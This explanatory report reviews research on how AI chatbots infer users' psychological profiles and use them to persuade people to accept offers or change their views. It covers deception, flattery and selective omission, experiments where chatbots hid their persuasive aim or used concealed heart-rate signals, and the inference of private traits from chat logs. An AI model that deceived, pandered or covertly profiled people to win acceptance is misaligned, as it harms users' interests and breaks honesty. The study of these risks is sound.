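# Whether an AI Could Persuade People to Accept Offers Tailored to Their Psychological Profiles

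## What offers, profiles and persuasion are

Personalised persuasion means trying to influence someone by using information about them. Salespeople and fundraisers have always done some of it by intuition. A chatbot built on a large language model (a program that has learned to write its own replies from vast amounts of text) can do it with many people at once and fit each reply to what the person has just typed. It is still unclear how well such a system could persuade someone to accept an offer if it had a good estimate of what they want, fear and believe, and whether it would do so by serving their interests or by deceiving them.

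In this report, an offer is any proposal that a person can accept or refuse, such as a product, a deal or a request for a donation. For example, a gym sells a three-month plan for $60, and a chat assistant on its website tries to sell the plan to a visitor, called the target. The assistant uses the conversation, and perhaps her past purchases, to form a psychological profile, an estimate of her traits, values, beliefs and wants that helps predict her response. The profile might indicate that she has a bad back, dislikes crowds and used to swim.

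### Changing the pitch or changing the offer

The assistant could tailor the wording, keeping the gym plan but talking about back strength to her and about muscle to the next visitor. Or it could tailor the offer by proposing something else, such as a $60 pass for the gym's pool.

Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, make the same distinction between the "end" of a request and the "means" of making it. They worked on reminder emails for a service that tracked people's physical activity. Every email asked the user to upload their data, and the system varied only the means, such as an appeal to expert authority or to what other users were doing. A conference paper on the same idea, *Selecting Effective Means to Any End*, contrasts this with a music recommender, which changes the songs to suit the listener. Kaptein and van Halteren's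 system kept a "persuasion profile" for each person, which estimated how well each kind of appeal worked on them. Such a profile can be quite good without containing anything about what the person wants to buy.

Most experiments tailor only the message, so they don't show what would happen if the AI could also choose what to offer.

One field experiment compared the effects of presentation and substance on a common scale, though it tailored neither to the individual. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of field evidence from economics and neighbouring subjects, describes a South African lender that mailed loan offers to its customers and randomly varied both the interest rate and the look of the letter. Including a photograph of an attractive woman had roughly the same effect on take-up as cutting the monthly rate by two percentage points, and so did showing one example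 loan instead of several. A two-point cut was large, given that monthly rates in the test ran from 3.25% to 11.75%.

### A model of saying yes

A very simple model of the decision is enough to compare different appeals. The target accepts when the benefit she perceives exceeds the cost she perceives:

accept if B + F > C

B is what she expects the plan to be worth to her, C is what she expects to pay, and F is what the act of accepting feels worth to her, apart from the plan. How well off she is afterwards depends on V minus P, where V is what the plan turns out to be worth to her and P is the price she actually paid.

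She knows the gym plan is worth $50 to her. It costs $60, so she refuses and neither gains nor loses. Three different assistants now take on the job.

A truthful one works out that she would rather swim and offers her the pool pass, which also costs $60 but is worth $80 to her. She accepts and ends up $20 better off. A panderer still offers the gym plan but tells her she sounds disciplined, the kind of person who gets the most out of a gym. The praise makes accepting feel worth $15 more, or $65 in total, so she signs up for $60. A deceiver also offers the gym plan but invents a $30 saving, such as a refund from her health insurer. She now expects $80 of benefit for $60, so she accepts. The refund never comes, and she has paid $60 for something worth $50 to her.

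She accepts in all three cases, so a sales report would count them alike. The pool pass and the imaginary refund even look identical to her when she chooses, since each seems to be worth $80 and costs $60. Counting acceptances therefore cannot show whether an AI has helped people or cheated them unless someone also finds out what V was.

The panderer's effect on her welfare is hard to judge. She is $5 ahead if the pleasure of the praise is real and counts as part of what she got, but $10 down if it has faded by the time she closes the page. DellaVigna and Gentzkow run into the same difficulty when they sort theories of persuasion into two families. In belief-based theories, a message works by changing what people think is true, which in this model means changing B or C. In preference-based theories, it works independently of beliefs, through F. Belief-based persuasion cannot leave perfectly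 rational listeners worse off, because they discount whatever an interested party tells them. The effect on welfare is harder to judge when persuasion works through emotion.

In one laboratory test that the survey recounts, real listeners didn't discount biased advice enough. Subjects estimated the number of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a closer view. When the experimenters paid the advisers for high guesses instead of accurate ones, and told everyone so, the subjects' estimates were still 28% higher. The deceiver's refund therefore has a decent chance of working on people like these subjects.

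F can also be the discomfort of refusing. In a door-to-door charity drive that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, some households got a notice the day before. The notice cut the share of people at home by 10 to 25%, and giving fell by 30% when the notice included a "Do Not Disturb" box. People who avoid an offer presumably expect that they would accept it and regret it.

The model gives the main kinds of appeal fairly exact meanings, though it is crude. Nobody has exact dollar values in mind, and the boundary between B and F is blurry. For example, a photograph on a loan letter might stir a feeling, or it might change what the reader notices or believes about the lender.

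### Four kinds of appeal

A **truthful appeal** tries to persuade by accurate and fairly chosen information. In the example the assistant changed the offer as well, but it need not have. If the visitor had valued the pool pass at only $55 because she thought the pool closed at five, telling her that it stays open until ten could have brought B up to its true level. Nor does a well-matched offer guarantee honesty, since an assistant could pick the pool pass and then lie about its price. (Authors disagree on whether finding someone a better deal is persuasion at all; DellaVigna and Gentzkow's definition leaves out monetary incentives.)

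**Selective description** influences the choice by stressing some things and playing down or leaving out others, without necessarily saying anything false. Suppose the gym plan's $50 value is $70 for the classes and equipment minus $20 for a tiresome journey across town. An assistant that describes the classes at length and never mentions the journey brings B to $70 using only true statements.

**Pandering** means telling people what they want to hear, or endorsing what they already believe, whether or not it serves them. Praise raises F, and agreement can also raise B. If the visitor is convinced that heavy weights will cure her back, an assistant that agrees with her sells the plan without introducing any new belief. Pandering isn't always harmful, since she would still be better off if the same compliments came with the pool pass.

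**Deception** causes a false belief in order to win acceptance.

| Appeal | Real value of the plan | Benefit as she sees it | Price | Result for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $50 | $60 | Refuses, $0 |
| Truthful, with a better-suited plan | $80 | $80 | $60 | Gains $20 |
| Selective description | $50 | $70 | $60 | Loses $10 |
| Pandering | $50 | $65, praise included | $60 | Loses $10, or gains $5 if the pleasure counts |
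| Deception | $50 | $80 | $60 | Loses $10 |

These categories overlap. An omission can leave the visitor with the false belief that the gym is round the corner, and an assistant that left out the journey for that purpose has deceived her. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) uses two terms from earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues. Narrow truthfulness means not stating falsehoods, especially ones the system could feasibly have recognised as likely to be false. Broad truthfulness also rules out misleading people with true statements. The narrow standard is easier to implement and check. It would rule out the invented refund but allow the silence about the journey and most flattery.

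### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Researchers who study harm from AI persuasion usually divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Their most widely used definitions come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), a team led from Google DeepMind. The paper defines rational persuasion as changing someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation means doing so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. The paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Burtell and Woodside don't make this distinction and count any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs as AI persuasion, whether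 or not anyone intended it.

El-Sayed and colleagues pair the division with another, between process harm and outcome harm. Process harm lies in how the persuader changed the person's mind; outcome harm lies in what followed. In terms of the gym, the first concerns the way B, F or C moved, and the second concerns V minus P. Honest persuasion can still end in outcome harm. Their example is someone whom an AI persuades, with good reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to. In a follow-up, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, hold that manipulation always does process harm, while outcome harm depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the change runs against the person's interests. (The European Union's AI Act looks mainly to outcomes.)

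Truthful appeals and deception fall on opposite sides of this divide, but flattery and cherry-picking are harder to place. El-Sayed and colleagues list flattery and sycophancy (a model's habit of agreeing with its user regardless of the facts) among the ways of building trust and rapport, and cherry-picking among the ways of altering the environment in which someone chooses. They give both groups an intermediate risk of harm, below deception and above personalisation, which ranks lowest. Telling a hurried traveller that the train is fast, and a climate-conscious one that it pollutes less, gives each a true reason that bears on what they care about. El-Sayed and colleagues add that personalisation can make manipulation more effective, as when someone prone to anxiety receives messages that stoke fear.

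They also concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". A fitness coach may cite solid evidence on the benefits of exercise while shaming the client about their body.

### How experiments measure persuasion

Some people who accept an offer after hearing an appeal would have accepted it anyway. To measure the appeal's effect, researchers randomly assign some people to receive it and others to a control group that does not. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar in all other respects, so a difference in acceptance larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the appeal.

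In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) give a clear case of persuasion. Across two experiments, they assigned each of 14,779 UK adults to one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes with an AI model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling. Afterwards everyone could sign the petition by entering their name and email address, and only people who completed every step counted as having signed. The persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

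A percentage point (pp) is the unit for the difference between two percentages. If the share of people who accept an offer rises from 20% to 25%, that is a rise of 5 pp, or a 25% increase in the number who accept. Some papers report odds ratios instead. The odds of accepting are the share who accept divided by the share who don't, so here they rise from 0.25 to 0.33, a ratio of about 1.33. These three figures can leave very different impressions of the same result.

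Economists sometimes go a step further and ask what share of the people who could still be persuaded an appeal won over. DellaVigna and Gentzkow call this the persuasion rate:

persuasion rate = 100 × (difference in acceptance) ÷ (difference in exposure × share not already persuaded)

In their example, a mailing raises voter turnout by only 1 percentage point. If 10% of the treatment group received the letter and 80% of people would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. A strongly persuasive message can therefore have a small effect on turnout if it reaches few people who weren't already going to vote.

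*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compares how often people chose a sponsored book with the 20% expected if they picked at random among five books. But shoppers don't pick at random, so a control group that chooses without any persuasion gives a better idea of how much the AI added.

Acceptance means actually taking up an offer, but much of the literature only asks people what they think, which is easier to measure. Effects on opinions and on actions can differ. In the petition experiments, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero.

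The decision model suggests one reason. Someone buys the gym plan only if they value it above its price, so an appeal that raises their valuation from $59 to $61 makes a sale, while one that raises it from $30 to $55 doesn't, even though it changes their opinion much more. In line with this, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

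Careful studies therefore measure opinions and actions separately. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with professional canvassers in one study of attitudes and another of real donations. Akbulut and colleagues measured whether the same people changed their beliefs, would commit to something in principle (signing a petition, consulting an adviser), and would give up part of a cash bonus. Their 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, either talked with an AI or read cards that argued for one side. On public policy, the AI did better than the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to agree to sign a petition, but the researchers detected no difference in donations. On investments, the AI did change what people did with their bonus. On health supplements, the groups differed in their beliefs but not in what they would commit to in principle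 or what they did with their bonus.

Even when participants in these experiments gave up money, the amounts were small. Hackenburg and colleagues paid bonuses of between 50p and £4, and donations came out of those bonuses. In the public-policy study, American participants could give away a $3 bonus. In both cases the researchers had just promised them the money, and such money is probably easier to give up than $60 of one's own.

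## How an AI learns a person's psychological profile

The gym's assistant could offer the pool pass only because it had worked out that the visitor would rather swim. To do that, it needed evidence about her, a way to turn the evidence into estimates, and a way to revise the estimates as she replied.

### What goes in

The most direct method is to give people a questionnaire. Companies can also look at what people buy, which shows what they were willing to pay for, and at what they click on or post, which shows what caught their attention. Conversations with chatbots are another source. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article about a framework by the researchers Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, points out that people often write to a chatbot as if to a confidant, and that a chatbot could prompt them to reveal whatever would help to target them.

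An AI may not need to prompt people to reveal personal information. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) examined 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. An AI classifier found personal information in 34.5% of them. A quarter of the flagged messages concerned work or education, 19% habits and lifestyle, 12% the writer's mood or personality, and only 1.5% political views. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a set of artificial chat histories for testing personalisation, is based on the observation that people rarely tell a chatbot who they are, but give it clues while asking for help with tasks such as writing an email or translating text.

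Zaman and Garimella studied 212 Indian users who donated their Google and YouTube histories as well as their chats. They could guess age, education and voting best from the chats, and gender, religion and income best from searches. Others besides the chatbot's owner can sometimes see a conversation too. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes how a tracking company with code on a chatbot's website can get both a user's email address and the subject of the chat.

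### From text to estimates

Processing a heavy user's entire history takes a lot of computation, so a system has to select which parts to use. The system in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) takes up to 100 of a person's latest ChatGPT conversations and up to four of their messages from each. When it draws an inference, it looks for related conversations and gives recent ones more weight.

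A language model then turns the selected text into a profile, which may be a paragraph of prose or a set of scores. The scores are usually for the Big Five, the most widely accepted set of personality traits in psychology: openness (to new ideas and experiences), conscientiousness (being organised and dependable), extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious or upset). Psychologists normally measure where a person falls on each scale with a questionnaire such as the IPIP-50, which has ten items for each trait.

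A prompt can be enough to get personality scores from a language model. *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits* uses a prompt that instructs the model to act as a social psychologist, score the writer of a text on each trait from −0.5 to +0.5 and, optionally, state its confidence from 0 to 1.

Those confidence figures matter when new evidence arrives. *AI YOU Town* (2026), which builds "digital twins" of its users, combines trait scores by Bayesian aggregation. In its simplest form, that is a weighted average:

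new estimate = (w₁ × old estimate + w₂ × estimate from the latest reply) ÷ (w₁ + w₂)

The more certain an estimate is, the larger its weight, w₁ or w₂. Suppose the AI has estimated the gym visitor's extraversion at 0.6 from her earlier chats, with a weight of 4. She now writes that she hates crowded classes, which on its own suggests 0.1, with a weight of 1. The new estimate is (4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.5.

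Weighted averaging works only if the weights are right, and they may not be. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that Piastra and Catellani found ChatGPT-4's stated confidence to be a poor guide to its accuracy. Averaging is also the wrong rule for preferences that change suddenly. If someone who wanted a pool pass joined another pool yesterday, the AI should drop that wish from her profile, however many earlier messages supported it.

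### How accurate the estimates are

Researchers usually check inferred traits against people's own questionnaire answers. The correlation between the two, r, is 0 if there is no linear relation and 1 if there is a perfect positive one.

Early results were modest. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) reports an average correlation of 0.29 for scores that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced from Facebook posts. Chatbots can do better in conversation, at least when their task is to assess the user's personality. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes an experiment in which correlations averaged about 0.45 with that task and were lowest when the chatbot acted as an ordinary assistant.

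The newest studies reach different conclusions. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, used seven commercial models to score people's personalities from daily video diaries or recordings of whatever was on their minds. The scores matched self-reports at least as well as established benchmarks, such as the agreement between people's self-ratings and others' ratings of them. The University of Michigan's news release about the study, *Say what's on your mind*, suggests that AI may understand people better than close friends and family do, but also says that the researchers didn't test this. For mental-health symptoms, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports an average correlation of r = 0.42 between AI ratings and self-reports, compared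 with 0.43 to 0.45 for ratings by people who know the person.

Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, had little success with the same approach. They gave GPT-5 mini interview transcripts from 518 people, averaging about 3,000 words each, and the best correlation for any trait was 0.16. They then fine-tuned another model, GPT-4.1 mini, by training it further on interviews with people whose scores they knew. For people outside the training data, the better run reached correlations of 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but it still failed on openness.

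Zhu and colleagues think the structured interviews may partly explain why prompting did so badly. Their measure was also rough, a questionnaire with only ten items. The high figures need some caution too, because they come from a single test group of about 100 people. The sample pooled firefighters, multiple sclerosis patients, students and others, who had answered different questions. If these groups differed in their average traits, the model could have done well partly by recognising which group a person belonged to.

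For one individual, even a respectable correlation leaves a lot of uncertainty. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the correlations above mean roughly this:

| Correlation | Variation between people accounted for | Chance of putting someone on the right side of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 3% | 55% |
| 0.29 | 8% | 59% |
| 0.42 | 18% | 64% |
| 0.72 | 52% | 76% |

Random guessing would place a person on the correct side of average for a trait 50% of the time. If a model's extraversion scores correlate with people's own answers at r = 0.42, someone it scores as more extraverted than 84% of people could plausibly fall anywhere from the 9th to the 99th percentile by their own answers. A seller with a million customers can still profit from getting the side right 59% of the time, though such errors reduce the gains from tailoring.

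### Predicting what will change someone's mind

A persuader needs to know a person's circumstances and beliefs more than her personality. The gym visitor accepts if B + F > C, and her extraversion is a poor guide to B, the benefit she expects. Her bad back affects B directly, as does a mistaken belief that the pool closes at five. Age and gender are even less precise guides. Kellogg Insight gives the example of an advertiser who shows a science-fiction fan a commercial for a fantasy film, not knowing that this fan can't stand dragons and elves.

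In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) try to predict persuasion directly, without a personality test. Their data come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes it. They use each poster's earlier writing, an average of 784 posts and comments, to predict which comments earned a delta.

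Park and colleagues' system first writes a search query about something the user's post leaves out. For a post on health-care policy, the query might be about whether the user values individual autonomy above collective benefit. The system retrieves the closest matches from the user's history, and a second model condenses them into a short profile. A third model then uses the profile to predict whether a given comment will succeed. No one knows what the ideal profile looks like, so the researchers trained the second model to write the kinds of profiles that led to better predictions.

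With Llama-3.3-70B as the predictor, the profiles raised F1 from 0.33 to 0.47. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model identifies most of the successful comments without many false alarms. It also depends partly on how readily the model predicts success. The chance that the model ranks a successful comment above an unsuccessful one doesn't depend on that, and it rose only from 65% to 68%. With GPT-4o mini, this chance fell slightly, from 64% to 63%.

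Profiles limited to demographics did worse than the trained ones, as one would expect if values and beliefs matter more. But values, personality traits, emotional characteristics, ways of thinking and interests each helped only sometimes, depending on the post and the predictor. When Park and colleagues ranked each user's past writings by how much they helped, any two of the three predictor models shared only about 1.25 of their top five. A profile that captured what influences a person should help more than one model, so some of the gain probably comes from fitting the profile to the predictor.

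### Persuading simulated people

Park and colleagues predicted the effect of comments that people had already written. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could use a profile while persuading. Ten models each talked with simulated clients. Another model, DeepSeek-v3.2, played the clients from written personas that the persuader couldn't see. The persuader had three turns to change the client's opinion, counsel them, or get them to agree to an everyday request such as a lift to the airport. DeepSeek-v3.2 also scored the results on a nine-point scale, and the best persuader, GPT-5.1, averaged 5.8.

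Showing persuaders the client's full profile improved their scores by 18% on average. Han and colleagues then tried the more realistic case, in which a small model trained for the purpose inferred the profile from the conversation. As a check, they also supplied the least similar profile in their collection. The everyday requests come closest to offers in this report's sense, and there the two persuaders they tested scored as follows:

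| Profile given to the persuader | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-v3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 3.34 |
| True profile | 5.09 | 4.53 |
| Inferred from the conversation | 4.16 | 3.82 |
| Deliberately mismatched | 3.02 | 3.08 |

The true profile helped a lot, the inferred one helped one persuader somewhat and the other hardly at all, and the wrong one made results worse. In counselling, it mattered much less whether the profile described the right person. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 5.25 without a profile, 5.44 with the mismatched one and 5.50 with the true one, so most of the small gain came from having any profile at all.

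These results assume that the simulated clients behave like people. Han and colleagues tested this by having five volunteers describe themselves and then argue with a persuader, while simulated copies of them did the same. Average scores were close, but across the 50 conversations the correlation between a real person's result and the copy's was only about 0.45 to 0.5. Simulations like these may be good enough for ranking models, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a particular person would agree to a request, such as driving to the airport.

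### Reading the body

A profile can also include things the target never says. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, asked 24 people to talk with GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations, in which the chatbot argued against one of their opinions. In two of them, it received a summary of these signals with every reply and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

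Before the disclosure, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing on and 2.33 with it off. Over the whole study, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without (26%). After the disclosure, the gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points, too small to distinguish from chance. That could be because people had become wary, or because those conversations always came last.

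It isn't clear whether the signals themselves made the chatbot more persuasive. Turning on sensing also turned on instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it, and no participant talked with a chatbot that had those instructions but false or missing readings. The chatbot's style also changed, with 68% of its replies containing a question mark when sensing was on, compared with 92% when it was off. People may have found the chatbot more persuasive when it made statements. Testing a chatbot that had the same instructions but received another person's heartbeat readings would help show whether the signals mattered.

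### Where profiles fail

An assistant can infer very little about a user from three lines of text, and some attributes take far more text to infer than others. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which users stated their demographics, then had Llama-3.3-70B guess those demographics from growing portions of the remaining history. When it guessed correctly, the model typically settled on the right gender within the first 5% of the history but needed 70% for age.

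Even with the full history, the model still relied on stereotypes. It mistook 165 of 360 women for men, often because they had asked about software or finance. It placed about half of the Pakistani users in the wrong country, usually the United States or Britain, if they wrote fluent English or seemed technically skilled. It put none of the 59 users over 45 in the right age group. These errors affect the same kinds of people repeatedly, so they don't average out as random errors would.

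Moods cause a different problem. The AI ratings in the psychiatric diary study also followed day-to-day changes in how people felt. That is useful to a seller who wants to know how someone feels tonight, but the AI can also mistake one bad evening for neuroticism. Giving recent messages more weight helps the AI track current moods but makes this mistake more likely. Some messages aren't about the writer at all. Zaman and Garimella found riddles told in the first person among the messages they examined by hand.

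## How much tailoring the wording adds

A profile can help a persuader choose its words only if different people respond best to different words. Suppose the gym's assistant has two pitches for the same $60 plan, one about back strength and one about muscle. If the pitch about back strength works better on everyone, the assistant should use it on every visitor, regardless of their profile.

### The gain from tailoring

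The gain from tailoring is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them, minus the average effect of the best single message:

gain = average effect of each person's own best message − average effect of the best single message

Take two groups of equal size and two messages, A and B, which raise acceptance by these amounts:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
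| A for everyone | 6 pp | 4 pp | 5 pp |
| B for everyone | 3 pp | 5 pp | 4 pp |
| The better message for each group | 6 pp (A) | 5 pp (B) | 5.5 pp |
| The worse message for each group | 3 pp (B) | 4 pp (A) | 3.5 pp |

Message A is the best single message, with an average effect of 5 percentage points. Perfect tailoring raises the average effect to 5.5 points, a gain of 0.5 points. All of that gain comes from group 2, because group 1 would get message A either way.

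Tailoring adds something only if the best message differs between the groups. The groups can respond differently without meeting that condition. If B moved group 1 by 5 pp and group 2 by 3 pp, group 1 would still be much easier to persuade, but A would work better than B in both groups, so tailoring would add nothing.

Mistakes in the profiles reduce the gain quickly. If the persuader puts people in the right group 75% of the time, group 1 moves by 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 3 = 5.25 pp and group 2 by 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.75 pp. The average is 5 pp, the same as sending everyone A. With less accurate profiles, tailoring does worse than A alone. A trait estimate that correlates with people's own answers at 0.42 puts about 64% of them on the right side of average, which would reduce the average effect to about 4.8 pp. The persuader could avoid this loss by sending A to everyone it wasn't sure about,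 so poor profiles would do harm only if it overestimated their accuracy.

Researchers often compare a matched message with a mismatched one. In the example, that comparison gives 5.5 − 3.5 = 2 pp, four times the real gain from tailoring. Other researchers show everyone the same message and check whether it works better on its intended audience. Message A would pass that test because it moves group 1 by 2 pp more than group 2, but it would also pass if it were the best message for both groups.

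### Ads matched to personality

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from three Facebook advertising experiments that Sandra Matz and colleagues published in 2017. The experiments reached more than 3.5 million people and used Facebook likes to estimate how extraverted or open to new experiences an audience was. Ads that matched the audience's personality got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ads. The experiments measured what people actually did, which few later studies have done. The increases are relative, however, and because very few people who see an online ad buy anything, the difference in percentage points was tiny.

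Other researchers objected that Facebook hadn't assigned viewers to the ads at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but the platform's algorithm decides which members of it see each ad, favouring people who seem likely to respond. Two versions of an ad can therefore reach different sorts of people, and one may sell more because its viewers were already more likely to buy. Matz and colleagues replied that the algorithm was very unlikely to explain their results. It would have had to find better customers for the matching ads in particular, not just good customers for ads in general. Researchers outside the platform can't easily rule that out, though, so the experiments are better evidence that the matched campaigns sold more than that the wording was the reason.

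Matz, Jacob Teeny and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by recruiting people directly. Their seven experiments, with 1,788 participants in total, used ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3 to write messages for particular kinds of people. In the first experiment, 120 participants compared pairs of iPhone ads, such as one for extraverts and one for people who are reserved and quiet. More extraverted people tended to prefer the extravert's ad. Openness and conscientiousness predicted preferences in the same way, but agreeableness didn't. The researchers found the same pattern among another 471 participants, and telling some of them that an AI had tailored the ads to personality made no detectable difference.

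These preferences show that people respond differently to different wording, which tailoring requires, but there was no untailored ad for comparison. The last experiment added one. ChatGPT wrote ads for 297 people whose personality scores the researchers had collected six to nine months earlier. Each person saw an ad for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers, both aimed at the trait that made that person most unusual, as well as a generic ad for each product. Based on only the first ad each person saw, tailoring raised the amount people said they would pay for the weekend by $117. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both ads, the difference was $58. For the sneakers, the differences were about $5 and $2, too small to distinguish from chance.

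The generic ads were a weak baseline. ChatGPT wrote five for each product from a one-line request for a short ad, and each participant saw one of the five at random. The formula calls for the best single message, which the researchers hadn't looked for. Some of the tailored ads' advantage might have disappeared if they had tested a few dozen generic ads and used the most persuasive one.

The difference between Rome and the sneakers may partly reflect what an ad can truthfully say about each. Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip offers more activities to highlight than a pair of shoes does. For example, an ad that tells a quiet reader about Rome's gardens gives them a reason to go that a generic ad might leave out. In the decision model, this raises B, the benefit the reader expects, by telling them something useful. This is still tailoring the wording, since the trip is the same, but it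 works partly because people want different things from a weekend in Rome.

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) took the other common approach and compared how different readers responded to the same ad. They showed each of 400 people one of four one-line ads for a fictional phone. GPT-3.5 wrote two of the ads, one for people high in openness and one for people high in neuroticism, and humans wrote the other two. After seeing the AI's openness ad, people high in openness rated their intention to buy at an average of 4.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.69 among other readers. After the AI's neuroticism ad, people high in neuroticism gave a lower average rating than other readers, 3.77 compared with 4.15, though that difference could easily be chance. Meguellati and colleagues think anxious people may become more cautious when an ad touches on their anxieties.

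The openness result could mean that the ad suited open people especially well, or that open people are keener on new phones regardless of the ad. The study had no untailored ad to help decide between these explanations. When participants later saw all four ads side by side, they chose one of the two openness ads 58% of the time, so an advertiser might have done well by showing everyone an openness ad.

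In a second study, with 800 people, Meguellati and colleagues dropped the profiles and used general appeals, such as expert authority or a product's popularity. People preferred the AI's ads to human ones 59% of the time, up from 51% in the first study. This doesn't show that general appeals beat tailored ones, because the second study also used much newer models and complete ads with pictures, and it compared AI ads with human ones, not tailored ads with untailored ones.

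### Political messages and conversations

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested this more directly on 8,587 Americans. Microtargeting means tailoring political messages to individuals or narrow groups. Participants first gave ten facts about themselves, including their age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had just written in support of a position on digital privacy, sanctions on China, NATO or renewable energy. The researchers gave GPT-4 between one and nine correct facts about the reader for some messages, incorrect facts for others, and no facts for a third set. In each case, they told it to choose its arguments, tone and style to be as persuasive as possible. A control group answered the questions about their opinions without reading a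 message.

Averaged over the four issues, the untailored messages moved opinion by 6.20 percentage points, the correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between the untailored and correctly tailored messages could be chance. But the tailored messages did clearly worse on two of the issues, moving opinion by 7.29 points rather than 11.94 on China and by 5.62 rather than 8.37 on NATO. Each additional fact GPT-4 was given about the reader added 0.13 points, which could also be chance.

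The estimated effect of correct tailoring depends on the comparison. Correctly tailored messages did 1.7 points better than wrongly tailored ones but 1.4 points worse than untailored ones. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, but a researcher who had left out the untailored messages could have formed a more favorable impression of tailoring.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also asked whether people are easier to persuade when they think through the arguments for themselves. They ran one experiment on immigration, with 1,862 participants, and one on how schools should handle controversial topics, with 1,819. GPT-4 tried to change each participant's existing view in one of four ways. It wrote a generic message, wrote one tailored to the participant's background and views, debated them for six turns, or conducted a "motivational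 interview". In this counselling technique, the interviewer asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change, rather than arguing with them.

Argyle and colleagues found that the generic message, the tailored message and the debate had similar effects, and that the interview often did worst. They had expected the generic message to work least well and the interview to work best. On immigration, the interview's effect on people's opinions was indistinguishable from zero. The approaches that worked moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points. People's willingness to vote for a candidate who took the AI's side changed by similar amounts.

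Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), and also found that tailoring had only a small effect. The study covers 19 models, 707 political issues and three experiments with 42,357 participants in the UK. (The preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), reported 76,977 participants.) According to *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper about the long-term effects of personalised chatbots, the researchers used people's demographic details or initial opinions in the model's instructions, in further training on examples, and in a personalised reward model, which scores possible replies by how persuasive that user is likely to find them.

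Other changes had much larger effects. Extra training for persuasiveness made some models up to 51% more persuasive, and which strategy the instructions specified made a difference of up to 27%. The more persuasive versions tended to make more checkable factual claims in each conversation. The changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

That result suggests why a profile might add so little. The larger the effect of the best single message, the less room there is for tailoring to improve on it. A chatbot that makes many claims will probably include some that appeal to group 1 and some that appeal to group 2, without knowing who is in which group. Even without a profile, it also adapts its replies to the user's objections, so these experiments measure what a profile adds to a conversation that is already partly tailored.

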